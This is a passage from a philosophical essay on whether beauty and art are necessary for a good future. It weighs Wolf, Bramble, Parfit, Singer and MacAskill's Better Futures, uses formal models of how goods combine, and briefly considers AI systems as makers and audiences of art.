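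A debunking argument can also undermine the views of the person who uses it. Evolution explains why we like pleasure and why we care whether our children are happy, so if such explanations discredit our love of art, they may discredit our concern for happiness too. The hedonist's best answer is that we know pleasure is good because we feel it, much as we know that toothache is bad. This is convincing about one's own pleasure but less so about a stranger's, and it gives us no reason to believe that nothing else is good.

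### Paintings that nobody needed

The philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Good-for-nothings* (2010) that great works can be good without making anyone better off. Her example is Gerrit Dou, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter. There are so many excellent paintings that nobody has time to see them all. If Dou had become a chemist, his customers would have bought other pictures and liked them as much, and Dou might have enjoyed chemistry, so perhaps nobody would have been worse off. But his pictures are wonderful, and it would have been a great shame if he had never painted them.

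One could object that Dou's paintings do benefit people, since museum visitors enjoy them. Wolf answers by distinguishing two senses of "good for". A dermatologist is good for her patients in the ordinary sense because she cures their rashes. But if a dozen equally good doctors had wanted her job, her patients would have been just as well off without her, so she isn't good for them in what Wolf calls the robust sense. Dou's paintings are similar, because without them museum visitors could have enjoyed other paintings just as much. Wolf thinks the paintings' value depends on their quality rather than on their benefits.

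Her second argument compares *Middlemarch* with *The Da Vinci Code*. Many people seem to enjoy Dan Brown's thriller more than Eliot's novel, yet many of us think *Middlemarch* would do them more good. To explain why, we mention its subtle characters, its prose and Eliot's understanding of society, which are also what make it a better novel. So we seem to explain the benefit by the quality of the book, which is the reverse of the explanation a welfarist needs.

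Wolf thinks art needs an audience capable of appreciating it, so she isn't defending Moore's beautiful world. If humanity had died out, she thinks, the destruction of the Louvre would be nothing further to regret. But she holds that being able to appreciate something is different from being able to benefit from it. She admits that she can't yet explain what is so good about beauty if not its benefit to us.

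Bramble answers each argument. Nearly every great work, he says, finds some people who love it more than anything they would have had instead. He loves the songs of the harpist Joanna Newsom, and if she had never taken up the harp, he would have heard other musicians and enjoyed them much less. With billions of people in the world, it would be strange if nobody felt this way about Dou. He adds that a work can make a life better in one respect without making it better overall, because each great novel offers a kind of benefit that no other novel does.

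This probably shows that some people would have been worse off without Dou, but it doesn't fully explain the shame. On Bramble's first point, the loss depends on how much more Dou's admirers like him than their second choice, and the difference may be very small. People who call it a shame are usually thinking about the pictures rather than his admirers.

Bramble argues that great novels such as *Middlemarch* give more pleasure than they seem to. We easily notice a thriller's pleasures, because they make us gasp and sweat, but some of the greatest pleasures are hard to notice. A patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks never thought about his sense of smell until he lost it, and then found his world much poorer. The pleasure of being absorbed in a great novel might go unnoticed in the same way. Even Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*, which devastates people, offers them the pleasures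 of immersion, insight and strong feeling.

He also thinks that a pleasure adds much more to a life if it is new. Lesser books mostly repeat one another, so each adds little to the life of someone who has already read a few. This would explain why life seems so pointless for the hog farmer in the philosopher David Wiggins's example, who grows corn to feed hogs to buy land to grow more corn. It would also explain why E is better than D, since no game or meal feels quite like a string quartet. But it implies that repeating a pleasure exactly adds little or nothing in itself, so a couple who have spent twenty perfect evenings by the same lake would gain hardly anything directly from the twenty-first. The appeal to hidden pleasures is also hard to test. If a man swears that he enjoyed the thriller more, we can't easily show whether he is right.

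Bramble's strongest objection concerns a great painting buried where nobody will ever dig. People exist who could appreciate it, so it seems to meet Wolf's condition, but there is no point in preserving it. Someone actually seeing the painting must therefore be what matters, and the natural explanation is that the value lies in seeing it. Moore could accept this and still deny that the painting is a mere means, because he thinks the value belongs to a whole that includes both the painting and the person looking at it.

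The dispute is smaller than it looks. In a note to her address, Wolf distinguishes a narrow idea of welfare, which covers a long and healthy life, from a wide one, which might include what the philosopher Robert Adams calls "enjoyment of the excellent". Someone who accepts the wide idea can say that everything good about E's music lies in the lives of the people who hear it, and still agree with Wolf that the music benefits them because it is excellent, not the other way around. Wolf would point out that this version of welfarism already assumes that some things are excellent whether or not they benefit anyone. But someone who holds it would agree with her about almost every pair of worlds.

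Only cases like Dou's distinguish the two views. Two futures could be equally good for the people in them, even on the wide idea of welfare, though one has an extra painter as good as Dou, whose admirers would have been just as happy with someone else. Many of us would prefer the one with the extra painter, although few would give up much for it.

### Pleasure without the painting

*Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* describes a meeting between Yudkowsky and the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery with a simulated version that was more fun than science. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take them. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone takes joy in it. Similarly, he wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where no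 one would see them.

Suppose a pill gave you exactly the feelings you would have at the best performance of Schubert's string quintet, without the music. Whether you would miss anything depends partly on whether aesthetic hedonists are right that beauty matters because it pleases us. A person can hold aesthetic hedonism without hedonism about well-being, or the reverse, but someone who holds both must conclude that the pill is as good as the concert if the pleasure is the same. On Bramble's theory of pleasure, only how an experience feels makes it pleasant, so a perfect pill would provide all the concert's pleasures. A different pill every night could also meet his requirement of novelty.

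Hedonists may be right that no drug could supply pleasure *in* music, but they still have to explain why that matters if a pill would be equally pleasant. If they answer that enjoying something real is better, they are appealing to a value other than pleasure, as Mill did.

The philosopher Dominic McIver Lopes rejects aesthetic hedonism altogether. In *Being for Beauty* (2018), he starts by observing that aesthetic life consists mostly of doing things, often in very specialised ways. An editor cuts a clumsy sentence, a gardener moves a rose and a DJ chooses the next record. Each works within a shared practice that has its own standards. The sentence's clumsiness gives the editor a reason to cut it because doing so would be an achievement in her practice. She may well enjoy it, but her reason doesn't depend on her enjoyment. Lopes thinks this explains specialisation better than hedonism does.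 If people only sought as much aesthetic pleasure as possible, it would be odd for a potter to spend thirty years on one kind of glaze.

Someone who takes the Schubert pill has achieved nothing, so on Lopes's account a future of such pills would have no aesthetic life, however pleasant it was. Lopes also allows for the value of making things, which Moore neglected in his account of contemplation. A population that wrote its own quintets would achieve something that a population of listeners would not, though good listening can be an achievement too.

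But the account doesn't by itself show that a world without these practices is missing anything. It explains why someone who is already a gardener has a reason to move the rose. Trainspotting has standards of achievement too. Nobody in D is failing at jazz, because jazz doesn't exist there. To conclude from Lopes's theory that E is better, we have to add that aesthetic achievement is good, either for the people who achieve something or for the world. A welfarist can accept that it is good for those people by adding achievement to her list of what makes a life go well.

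### Culture as the point of existence

Wolf thinks art has some value beyond its benefits. Friedrich Nietzsche claimed far more in *The Birth of Tragedy* (1872), that existence and the world are justified only as an aesthetic phenomenon. He is the most famous defender of the view that excellence matters more than comfort or happiness, which is a form of perfectionism.

Andrew Huddleston reads Nietzsche as saying that human beings have no worth simply by being human and must earn it by contributing to a great culture. Most of us can't write symphonies, but we can help those who do. On this reading, a serf who hauled stone for Chartres cathedral had a better life than a comfortable office worker in a culture that produces nothing great. This sounds like an extreme objective list theory of well-being, with contributing to a great culture as the only item on the list. As with Wolf, though, the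 greatness of the cathedral explains why hauling stone was good for the serf.

The philosopher Richard Chappell set out this view as a challenge to effective altruism, then rejected it. People who accepted it would search the world for undiscovered Beethovens and see much less value in health programmes that only made people comfortable. They would also fear a future of effortless pleasure, because it might be happy yet contain almost nothing they valued. Chappell finds this dismissal of suffering incredible. But he finds the attack on mere pleasure persuasive, and it moved him towards objective list theories. He hopes for a future whose people are both happy and excellent. One reader replied that ending great suffering, as the eradication of smallpox did, is itself a great cultural achievement, and Chappell agreed.

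We can test perfectionism by altering World C, where conscious drudges have nothing aesthetic in their lives. In the new version, they are building the most beautiful cathedral there will ever be, which a few visitors will admire. A strict Nietzschean should prefer this world to D, where everyone is healthy, curious and fond of one another, but it is very hard to believe that he would be right. The drudges would also take no comfort in learning that their lives were going very well without their noticing.

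In *An Axiology of Aesthetics for Existential Risk*, Ishan Raval (2023) treats beauty as the reason humanity's survival matters. He asks why we want the human enterprise to continue. Writers on existential risk (risks to humanity's whole future) have mostly left this question open or answered that future people will enjoy their lives. Raval argues that examining the question shows that we value things aesthetically, and that this leads to an objective and transcendent idea of the good. He also argues that this idea would give people more passion for protecting the world than utilitarianism does.

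The last claim may be true. More people have wept over a burning cathedral than over a sum of future well-being. But an inspiring belief can be false. And even if we do value things aesthetically, it takes a further argument to show that the good is aesthetic, just as Chakrabarti needed one to get from what people prize to what is good. If an asteroid were heading for the friendly and healthy people of World D, we would have a very strong reason to deflect it, though it threatened nothing beautiful that anyone there had ever enjoyed. So beauty can't be the only reason to want a civilisation to survive, though it could be one of them.

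James Fanciullo gives a general argument against adding such reasons in *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024). He discusses philosophers who think that humanity's survival has some value beyond the welfare of future people. He first says that extinction is clearly better than an endless future in which everyone is miserable, and nearly everyone can agree, including the philosophers he criticises. He then asks how much the extra value is worth. By changing one life at a time, we can turn a future in which every life is barely worth living into one in which every life falls just short of that. Somewhere in between, the good and bad lives will almost balance.

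To apply this to art, let a life barely worth living count as 1, a life just short of that as −1, and the extra value of humanity's art as 10. If there are four more bad lives than good ones, total welfare is −4. Adding the art brings the future's value to 6, so it is better than extinction even though its lives are bad on balance. Someone could avoid this result by saying art loses its extra value whenever total welfare is below zero, but Fanciullo thinks such restrictions would be arbitrary.

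The people with bad lives might fairly complain that the 10 does nothing for them, since their welfare already includes whatever they enjoy in the art. But on these figures the result isn't shocking, because a future with a huge population, a handful too many slightly bad lives and all of art may be better than nothing. It would be shocking if art counted for a billion, because art could then outweigh whole generations of misery. The argument therefore gives us a good reason to reject Nietzsche's extreme view, but it is much weaker against someone who gives art only a modest value of its own.

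### The museum wing

The philosopher Peter Singer raises the same problem about money. In *Good Charity, Bad Charity*, a 2013 newspaper article, he imagines a donor who can give $100,000 to an art museum or to a charity that prevents blindness from trachoma, an infectious eye disease. The museum wants a new $50 million wing that a million people a year will enjoy for 50 years, so her donation would fund better visits for 100,000 people. If preventing a case of blindness costs $100, as Singer assumes, the same donation could save 1,000 people from 15 years of blindness.

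To compare these, Singer imagines a demon that blinds one in every hundred visitors to the new wing, each for 15 years. Nobody sensible would go in. Singer thinks we should stay out even if the demon blinded only one visitor in a thousand. If so, the harm of one case of blindness is at least as great as the benefit of a thousand better visits. The donation to the museum provides only a hundred better visits for each case of blindness the same money could have prevented, so the other charity does at least ten times as much good.

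The demon measures only what the wing is worth to its visitors, because people deciding whether to go in are thinking about their own eyes and enjoyment. If art also has value beyond anyone's welfare, Singer has left it out. If each better visit counts as 1 and each case of blindness as −1,000, the museum donation produces 100,000 units of enjoyment, while the other donation prevents 1,000,000 units of harm. To make up the difference, the donor's share of the wing would need more than 900,000 units of further value, over nine times what it is worth to all the visitors she paid for. Hardly anyone who believes in the final value of art thinks it is that large. Wolf's point that there is already more great art than anyone has time for makes it even less likely that one more wing is so valuable.

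So a person can give to the trachoma charity and still believe that art is good for its own sake, because what is most urgent can differ from what is good in itself. After an accident, people need bandages before string quartets, although a bandage is only a means and a quartet may be good in itself. If someone rescues the children from a burning house before the Vermeer, we don't conclude that she values the painting only as a means.

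Welfarists have trouble with suffering too. Skelton discusses the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's example of Jones, a technician who is trapped in a television station during a World Cup match and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes, and waiting until the match ends would mean another hour of shocks. If we add up everyone's pleasure and pain, a large enough audience justifies leaving him there, whether they are watching football or opera. Singer's calculation works the same way. If the new wing drew ten million visitors a year rather than one million, the donation would provide a thousand better visits for each case of blindness, and a welfarist who used the figures above would have to judge the two options equally good. Those who think this is wrong need a rule that stops an audience's pleasure from outweighing the suffering of someone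 like Jones, and people who think art is good for its own sake can adopt such a rule just as easily.

Singer's conclusion also depends on how cheaply money can relieve suffering. As trachoma becomes rarer, the remaining cases will be harder to find and treat, and each donation will prevent less blindness. At some point the museum would become the better choice even for a strict welfarist. Someone who thinks art also has value of its own would favor the museum a little earlier.

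## What it would take for aesthetic value to be necessary

When Peter Singer compared a new museum wing with treatment for trachoma, he measured both on a single scale. On such a scale, enough of one good can make up for the lack of another, even if art has some value of its own. People who say that a good future *needs* beauty usually mean that other goods cannot make up for its absence. Whether they are right depends on how the value of beauty combines with the value of other goods.

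### Ways of combining goods

Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on welfare (*w*, which here includes friendship), knowledge (*k*) and aesthetic value (*b*). To keep the scores separate, we count any benefit people get from beauty under *b* rather than *w*. World E scores 1 on all three. World D has flourishing minds but nothing aesthetic, so *w* = *k* = 1 and *b* = 0. World A, the drab industrial economy with nobody in it, scores 0 on all three.

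One simple measure of a future's value is the average of its scores:

V = (*w* + *k* + *b*) / 3

By this measure E is worth 1 and D is worth 0.67. Beauty is necessary in the contributory sense, because adding it improves a future that is otherwise the same, but it isn't necessary in the threshold sense, because D is well above zero. But if beauty carried 90% of the weight, D would be worth only 0.1, so even an additive view can make beauty necessary in the ceiling sense.

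Adding up the goods can't make beauty necessary in the no-substitute sense. Take a middling future that scores 0.5 on every good and 0.5 overall. If it loses all its beauty, raising welfare and knowledge to 0.75 brings it back to 0.5, and raising them further makes it better than it was. This doesn't show up in World E because its welfare and knowledge are already at the top of the scale. If those goods had no upper limit, enough of them could make up for lost beauty whatever the weights.

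We could multiply the scores instead:

V = *w* × *k* × *b*

Now D is worth 0, like A, and no amount of friendship can raise that, because anything times zero is zero. This makes beauty necessary in the threshold, ceiling and no-substitute senses. But it makes welfare and knowledge necessary in the same way, so beauty has no special status. It also gives a low value to futures that have only a little beauty. A civilisation that had everything else and a hundredth of E's beauty would be worth 0.01.

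A weighted product is gentler:

V = *w*^0.45 × *k*^0.45 × *b*^0.1

Raising *b* to the power of 0.1 means taking its tenth root, which greatly increases small scores. D is still worth 0, but a future with *b* = 0.01 is worth 0.63, so the first hundredth of E's beauty adds more value than all the rest combined. Someone who held this view could call beauty strictly necessary and still not worry much about the future of opera, as long as people sometimes sang at home.

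A third kind of structure has a pass mark. Suppose a future is worth the average of its scores if *b* is at least 0.05, and nothing otherwise. D is then worth nothing, and so is a future with *b* = 0.049, while one with *b* = 0.05 and everything else perfect is worth 0.68. The last two might differ by only a few folk songs, and it is hard to see how those could matter that much. Under a milder rule, a future below the pass mark can't be worth more than 0.3. D would then be good but nowhere near the best, so beauty would be necessary only in the ceiling sense.

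Finally, a lexical ranking orders futures by beauty first and uses welfare and knowledge only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses later letters only to break ties. D then ranks below every future with any beauty, including one in which people live in misery and drudgery but have one pretty tune. This is an extreme form of the no-substitute sense. D still ranks above A, because the two tie on beauty and D has more of everything else. A ranking also doesn't tell us which futures are good, so someone can rank D below the miserable future with the tune and still call D good.

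| Structure | Value of D | Value of D with *b* = 0.01 | Sense of "necessary" it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | Contributory |
| Product | 0 | 0.01 | Threshold, ceiling and no-substitute |
| Weighted product | 0 | 0.63 | The same, but a trace is enough to avert most of the loss |
| Pass mark | 0 | 0 | Threshold and ceiling |
| Pass mark with a limit of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Ceiling |
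| Lexical ranking | Below any future with beauty | Above D, below any future with more beauty | No-substitute |

### Putting a number on World D

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) defines these numbers using gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and the best future we could realistically reach counts as 1. A future is worth 0.67 if getting it for certain is just as good as a gamble with a 67% chance of the best future and a 33% chance of extinction.

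Suppose E is the best future we could reach. If D is worth 0, then a one-in-a-million chance of E, with extinction otherwise, is better than D for certain. An outsider who wished the people of D well would have to hope that something would put them all through this lottery for a tiny chance of music. Hardly anyone will believe that. MacAskill notes that it can be wrong to gamble with other people's lives even when the gamble is the better prospect. But this lottery seems to be the worse prospect as well as the wrong choice, so his point doesn't defend the claim that D is worth 0.

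So D is worth a good deal, and beauty isn't necessary in the threshold sense. It is harder to say how much D is worth. Readers who would rather have D for certain than a 90% chance of E value D at more than 0.9. Those who would rather have even a 50% chance of E value D at less than 0.5, and can fairly call beauty necessary in the ceiling sense.

### The Better Futures model

*Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, argues mainly that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter about as much as survival itself. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the futures in which we survive are on average only a tenth as good as they could be. Removing all the risk to survival would then gain 2% of the best future's value (20% of 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% of 90%).

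This argument assumes that a very good future is hard to reach by accident. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, defends that assumption, and multiplication is one of its main tools. In the essay's simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. One future in a thousand is worth about 0.48 or more. A future that beats three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, about 7% as much as one worth 0.48.

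When factors are multiplied, a single low score can remove nearly all of a future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six factors with scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. If the 0.03 is the score for beauty, this future is close to World D, and perfect beauty would raise its value from 0.021 to 0.71. But if we use the tenth root of the beauty score, as in the weighted product, the same future is worth about 0.50. We can't use the model to work out how much value a lack of beauty removes until somebody decides how steeply value falls as beauty declines, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't try to settle that.

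The essay supports multiplication with a comparison to individual lives. Someone may have good friends, money and a fine job, but chronic pain or severe depression alone can bring a life that is otherwise among the best down close to the average. This is true, but pain and depression are bad in themselves, whereas D only lacks something good. A closer comparison is someone who gets no pleasure from music. He misses a great deal, but nobody thinks this brings his life most of the way down to zero.

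Beauty appears in the essay mainly as one item on a list of things that might make a life go well. Today, hedonists and believers in objective goods recommend much the same things, because money, schooling and health promote both pleasure and the other goods. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between the two views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't take a side. It might fill the universe with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. If knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty matter for their own sake, that future would lose nearly all the value it could have had. But if only feelings matter, a civilisation of artists, scholars and friends would be a great waste, because the same resources could have produced far more bliss.

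We can learn little about beauty from happiness machines, since they may lack friends and knowledge too. The essay briefly mentions a possibility closer to D, in which a free and prosperous society bans some of the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or disruptive, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. If such a society banned music and pictures but kept everything else, the result would be something like D, and its citizens might never realise what they had given up.

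The series also shows how easily a future can fall short of the best. Its "common-sense utopia" has a hundred billion happy and free people and an Earth restored to a natural paradise, so it resembles World E more than World D. But on some moral views, value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value. World E would fall just as far short if it never expanded beyond the Milky Way.

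On these views, beauty is necessary in the ceiling sense only if the best use of matter and energy includes it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the best arrangement might be a planet with a long history, which would probably have songs, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, which might have none.

### Objections to multiplying

The post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to let the factors run only from 0 to 1, because we could easily produce futures that are worse than nothing. Allowing negative scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that a world of misery has *w* = −1 and that *k* and *b* are both 1, so the product is −1. Destroying all the beauty in that world would lower *b* to 0 and raise the product to 0, which would count as a great improvement. And if extreme ugliness scores −1, a world both miserable and hideous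 is worth +1, the same as E, so multiplication makes sense only among futures that are already good in every respect.

The same critic complains that the conclusion becomes extreme as the number of factors grows. With hundreds of them, the average future might have about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. This would also weaken the practical case for protecting beauty. Raising beauty from 0.1 to 1 multiplies a future's value by ten, but if its other factors multiply to one in a billion, the future still has only a billionth of the maximum value.

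A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one needn't be barren or hollow. Our own world, even without any of its pain and harm, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. So even if D is worth only a thousandth of the best future, it needn't resemble A and could be a delightful place to live.

### Whether value is fragile

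In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) makes the best-known claim that losing one thing could mean losing everything of value. He argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with a detailed and reliable copy of human values shapes it. He would welcome a future unlike the present, with strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks that human value has several parts, and that for some of them, "A single blow and all value shatters."

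Yudkowsky gives three examples. A mind might have nearly every human value except our dislike of repetition, and so replay one perfect experience forever. Another might want the right feelings but not care whether they were about anything real, so it might feel it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it hadn't. A third might care about real discoveries but not about experience, and fill the universe with findings that nobody was there to enjoy, though he isn't sure that this is possible.

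Beauty is not among the examples, and Yudkowsky says that only some values are such that losing one would ruin the future. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three values whose loss would do the most damage. World D can have all of these. Towards the end of *Value is Fragile*, he describes the civilisation he hopes for, with conscious beings who enjoy varied experiences, are in touch with something besides their own pleasure, and learn, discover and choose freely. D fits this description too. *Value is Fragile* therefore does not directly support the idea that losing beauty would ruin the future.

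Boredom has some bearing on art. A mind that loved beauty but never tired of anything might repeat the slow movement of Schubert's quintet for a trillion years. Most of us would find that future bleak, even though the music is superb. Someone who wants a future rich in art should want new art as well as good art.

Yudkowsky is describing what happens when a powerful mind pursues an incomplete set of values. Suppose such a mind maximises welfare and knowledge but ignores beauty, and so produces D. If value is the average of the three goods, the omission removes a third of it. All value is lost only if the goods multiply, or combine in some other way that makes the total zero when one is missing, and nobody has shown that this is true of beauty.

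Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as the claim that a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will be worth little by the standards of another agent whose values differ slightly. This claim can be false if some of the values are easy to satisfy. For example, a paperclip maximiser would satisfy someone who only wants at least one paperclip to exist. The claim can also be false if the more powerful agent is a little "nice", in that it gives some weight to what the other agent wants.

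A little niceness towards art lovers might make the future much better. If a ruler who cares about welfare and knowledge lets art lovers have enough resources to bring *b* up to 0.01, the value of the future rises from 0 to 0.63 under the weighted product. Under the plain product, it rises only to 0.01, so nearly all the possible value is still missing.

### Mozart, muzak and potatoes

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) argues more directly that nothing can replace the best things in life, with music as his main example. He compares ten billion people whose lives are all excellent with Z, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Nothing bad happens in Z, but the only good things there are potatoes and muzak, the bland recorded music that shops and lifts used to play. If we simply add up whatever makes life worth living, a large enough Z must be better,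 which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In the same way, a huge heap of bottles with one drop of milk in each may hold more milk than a row of full ones.

Parfit found the conclusion that Z is better repugnant for two reasons: the lives in Z are poor, and most of the good things in life have disappeared. To separate these reasons, he imagined a version of Z in which everyone has one of the best experiences once, and muzak and potatoes the rest of the time. He still found it hard to believe that this was better than ten billion excellent lives, but the conclusion seemed less repugnant to him. So part of what troubles us is the loss of certain things from the world, apart from how well each person lives.

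Parfit called the view that builds on this reaction perfectionism. He imagined a long series of changes, each of which takes a little from the best-off people and gives much more to others who are worse off. Each change seems to be an improvement, but together they lead to something like Z. But suppose the first change means losing Mozart's music, the second Haydn's, the third Venice, and the fourth Verona. A perfectionist can say that losing Mozart makes the first change a bad one overall, even if the people affected gain a great deal on balance. The objection has to come early in the series, because by the end the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero*, and nobody could refuse to help the worst-off people in order to save that.

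Parfit distinguished perfectionism from the elitist view that the best-off people matter most, which he considered morally monstrous. A perfectionist cares that Mozart's music exists and that people hear it, whoever they are. Even so, Parfit said perfectionism seemed to him "at times, crazy".

The same claim would make beauty necessary in the no-substitute sense. Turning E into D would mean losing Mozart, Haydn and Venice, and on this view longer holidays could never make up for that. But great works are probably not all irreplaceable in this way. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, and only seven survive complete. The loss is very sad, but few people would say that all the medicine, friendship and discovery since then haven't made up for it. The claim is more plausible for the loss of all great art than for the loss of any one artist's work.

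Parfit also applied his view to a single life. He would rather have a hundred years of extremely high quality than live for ever on muzak and potatoes, although every day of the endless life would be worth living. As evidence about beauty, this choice has the same limitation as the one between Haydn's life and the oyster's. Parfit's best things in life include close relationships and creative work as well as aesthetic experience, so a person might choose the century mainly for its loving relationships.

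### From Mozart to muzak in small steps

Parfit raised the main difficulty himself. Newman, the Victorian cardinal, could say that no amount of pain is as bad as the smallest sin because pain and sin are quite different, but Mozart and muzak are not so different. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, someone else is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak. It is hard to believe that one evening of the best music is worth more than any number of evenings of the next best. But if enough of the next best can always make up for losing the best, we can repeat the trade at every step and end up preferring a great deal of muzak to Mozart.

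Parfit's answer, given thirty years later in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), rests on the idea that we can't compare very different things precisely. Suppose that a career as a fairly successful writer would be neither better nor worse for you than a career as a doctor. Slightly more success as a writer probably wouldn't make writing the better choice, as it would if the two careers were precisely equal, because the two lives are too different for such a small change to determine which is better. Parfit calls such careers imprecisely equally good.

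This weaker kind of equality is not transitive. The doctor's life is neither better nor worse than either writer's, yet the slightly less successful writer's life is clearly worse than the other writer's. Parfit uses this to block the step-by-step argument that leads to muzak. Whenever we trade a slight loss of quality for a much larger quantity, the result is neither better nor worse, but after enough trades it can be clearly worse than what we started with. So enough of the best music can be better than any amount of the worst, without a sharp line between great and merely good music.

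The reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it has to reject some very attractive trades. In one of Parfit's examples, a small group of people live at level 101, and for each of them a million others live at level 95. If everybody lived at level 99 instead, a million people would gain 4 points for each person who lost 2. Parfit has to deny that this would be an improvement, because accepting it would help lead him to the Repugnant Conclusion. He admits that the denial isn't plausible in itself, and defends it only as less implausible than that conclusion.

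The strength of this defence depends on how repugnant the conclusion really is. *The Repugnant Conclusion Isn't* blames our reaction on a failure of imagination, because a reader who hears "muzak and potatoes" may picture something like a medieval peasant. *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* argues that some instances of the conclusion don't seem repugnant at all. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, points out that a life can have very low welfare because its ecstasies barely outweigh its agonies, or because all its good things are of poor quality. People with the first kind of life might hear Mozart every week, so a huge population with very low welfare could still have great art.

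Even readers who share Parfit's reaction can't conclude much from it about beauty alone. In another example, he compares two worlds with the same very large population. In one, a few people live at level 200 and everyone else lives at level 1. In the other, everyone lives at level 2, which nearly doubles the total and divides it equally. Parfit thinks the equal world is worse, because lives at level 2 contain no art. But they also contain no science, deep love, friendship or achievement, and nobody there is morally good.

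World D has lost only the first item on that list. To test whether beauty in particular is irreplaceable, we could compare ten billion people in E with a trillion people in D, all of them healthy, curious and fond of one another. Some of us will still choose E, but the choice is much less obvious than the one between excellent lives and muzak. The size of the population in D also seems to matter, which it shouldn't if no quantity of other goods could make up for beauty.

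### Whether World D is possible

Parfit found that a life of just muzak and potatoes was harder to imagine than he had first thought. In 2016 he pointed out that even if people like us lost nearly everything, some of them could make their lives fairly good by composing long poems in their heads or thinking about intellectual problems. Some political prisoners have lived fairly well in solitary confinement. He therefore populated Z with beings whose minds are much simpler than ours.

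World D has the same problem, but it can't use the same solution, because its people have to be as clever and affectionate as the people in E. If we put people like us in D, somebody would soon start humming. One might conclude that D is impossible:

1. A mathematician who looks for a proof has to choose among countless lines of thought, and a sense of elegance helps her to choose.
2. Friends enjoy each other's jokes, voices and ways of telling a story.
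3. Many ordinary pleasures, such as the smell of bread or the look of fresh snow, are aesthetic.
4. So a world without anything aesthetic would also lose much of its knowledge, friendship and pleasure.
5. So no world can have *w* = *k* = 1 and *b* = 0.

The first step shows that a sense of elegance is useful to minds like ours, but other minds might manage without it. Elegant proofs are often short and apply to many problems, and a mathematician in D could look for those features directly. Friendship could survive too, since a woman can love her brother dearly and find his voice neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Their conversation would be duller if neither ever enjoyed a well-told story, but they would still be close.

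The third step depends on how widely we use the word "aesthetic". If it covers every enjoyment of how things look, sound, smell or taste, it is very hard to imagine happy people without aesthetic experience. But a future of hot baths and good soup would then have aesthetic value, and the claim that a good future needs such value would imply almost nothing about beauty, let alone art. If "aesthetic" covers only what is rewarding to contemplate, the claim is more interesting but the argument is weaker, because people can enjoy soup without contemplating it.

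Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that flourishing minds always bring some beauty with them. That is no reason to think the beauty makes their world better. A tree valued for its fruit also casts a shadow on a sunny day, but the shadow may add nothing to the tree's value. The argument would also make protecting beauty less urgent, since anyone who secured friendship and knowledge would get some beauty too, though not necessarily any paintings.

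It also would not establish the threshold claim, because simpler minds could still live without beauty. Parfit mentions cows munching grass and lizards basking in the sun. A planet of contented cows that found nothing beautiful would have no aesthetic value, except perhaps the unappreciated beauty of its hills, and we could imagine gravel and hay in their place. Most people would still think this planet better than a lifeless one.

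If D is impossible, though, we should be less confident in our judgements about it. Someone who thinks that D is a good world may be imagining, without noticing, that the friends enjoy the view on their walk by the sea. To avoid this problem, we can give D a trace of beauty, so that *b* = 0.01 and its people now and then notice a sunset. This world is surely possible. By the plain product, a 2% chance of E with extinction otherwise would be better than having this world for certain. By the pass mark of 0.05, any chance of E, however small, would be better. Both results are very hard to believe, so we can reject these two structures without first deciding whether D is possible.

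The average and the weighted product both pass this test, and they give similar values for the world with a trace of beauty, 0.67 and 0.63 respectively. But doubling *b* to 0.02 adds about 0.003 to the average and 0.045 to the weighted product. On the weighted product, then, a few more songs would do far more good in a world with hardly any than in one already full of them.

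## AI systems as makers and audiences of art

World E contains beauty and people who appreciate it, but those people needn't be human. Suppose humanity has died out or retired, and AI systems run a peaceful civilisation in which they keep learning and cooperating. If they are conscious and enjoy beautiful things, their world is a version of E. If they are conscious but indifferent to beauty, it is closer to D. If they aren't conscious, it is only A or B, however much they learn and cooperate.

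### Three roles

An AI system could make beautiful things, make art, or appreciate what it or anyone else has made. It might do any of these without the others.

Something can make beautiful patterns without consciousness or any idea of what it is making. Frost makes patterns like ferns on a window, but it has no idea of a fern, and nobody supposes that it is conscious.

Making art also requires an intention about the work. A composer who slows the last bar because the song is about a farewell has such an intention, while frost forming a pattern on a window does not. It is unclear whether such an intention requires consciousness. A company can intend to close a factory, although it probably has no experiences of its own. Similarly, a program might try several endings for a song and keep the one it predicts will sound most like a farewell. But some people think a song about grief means something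 only if its maker knows what grief is like, so they will want a conscious composer.

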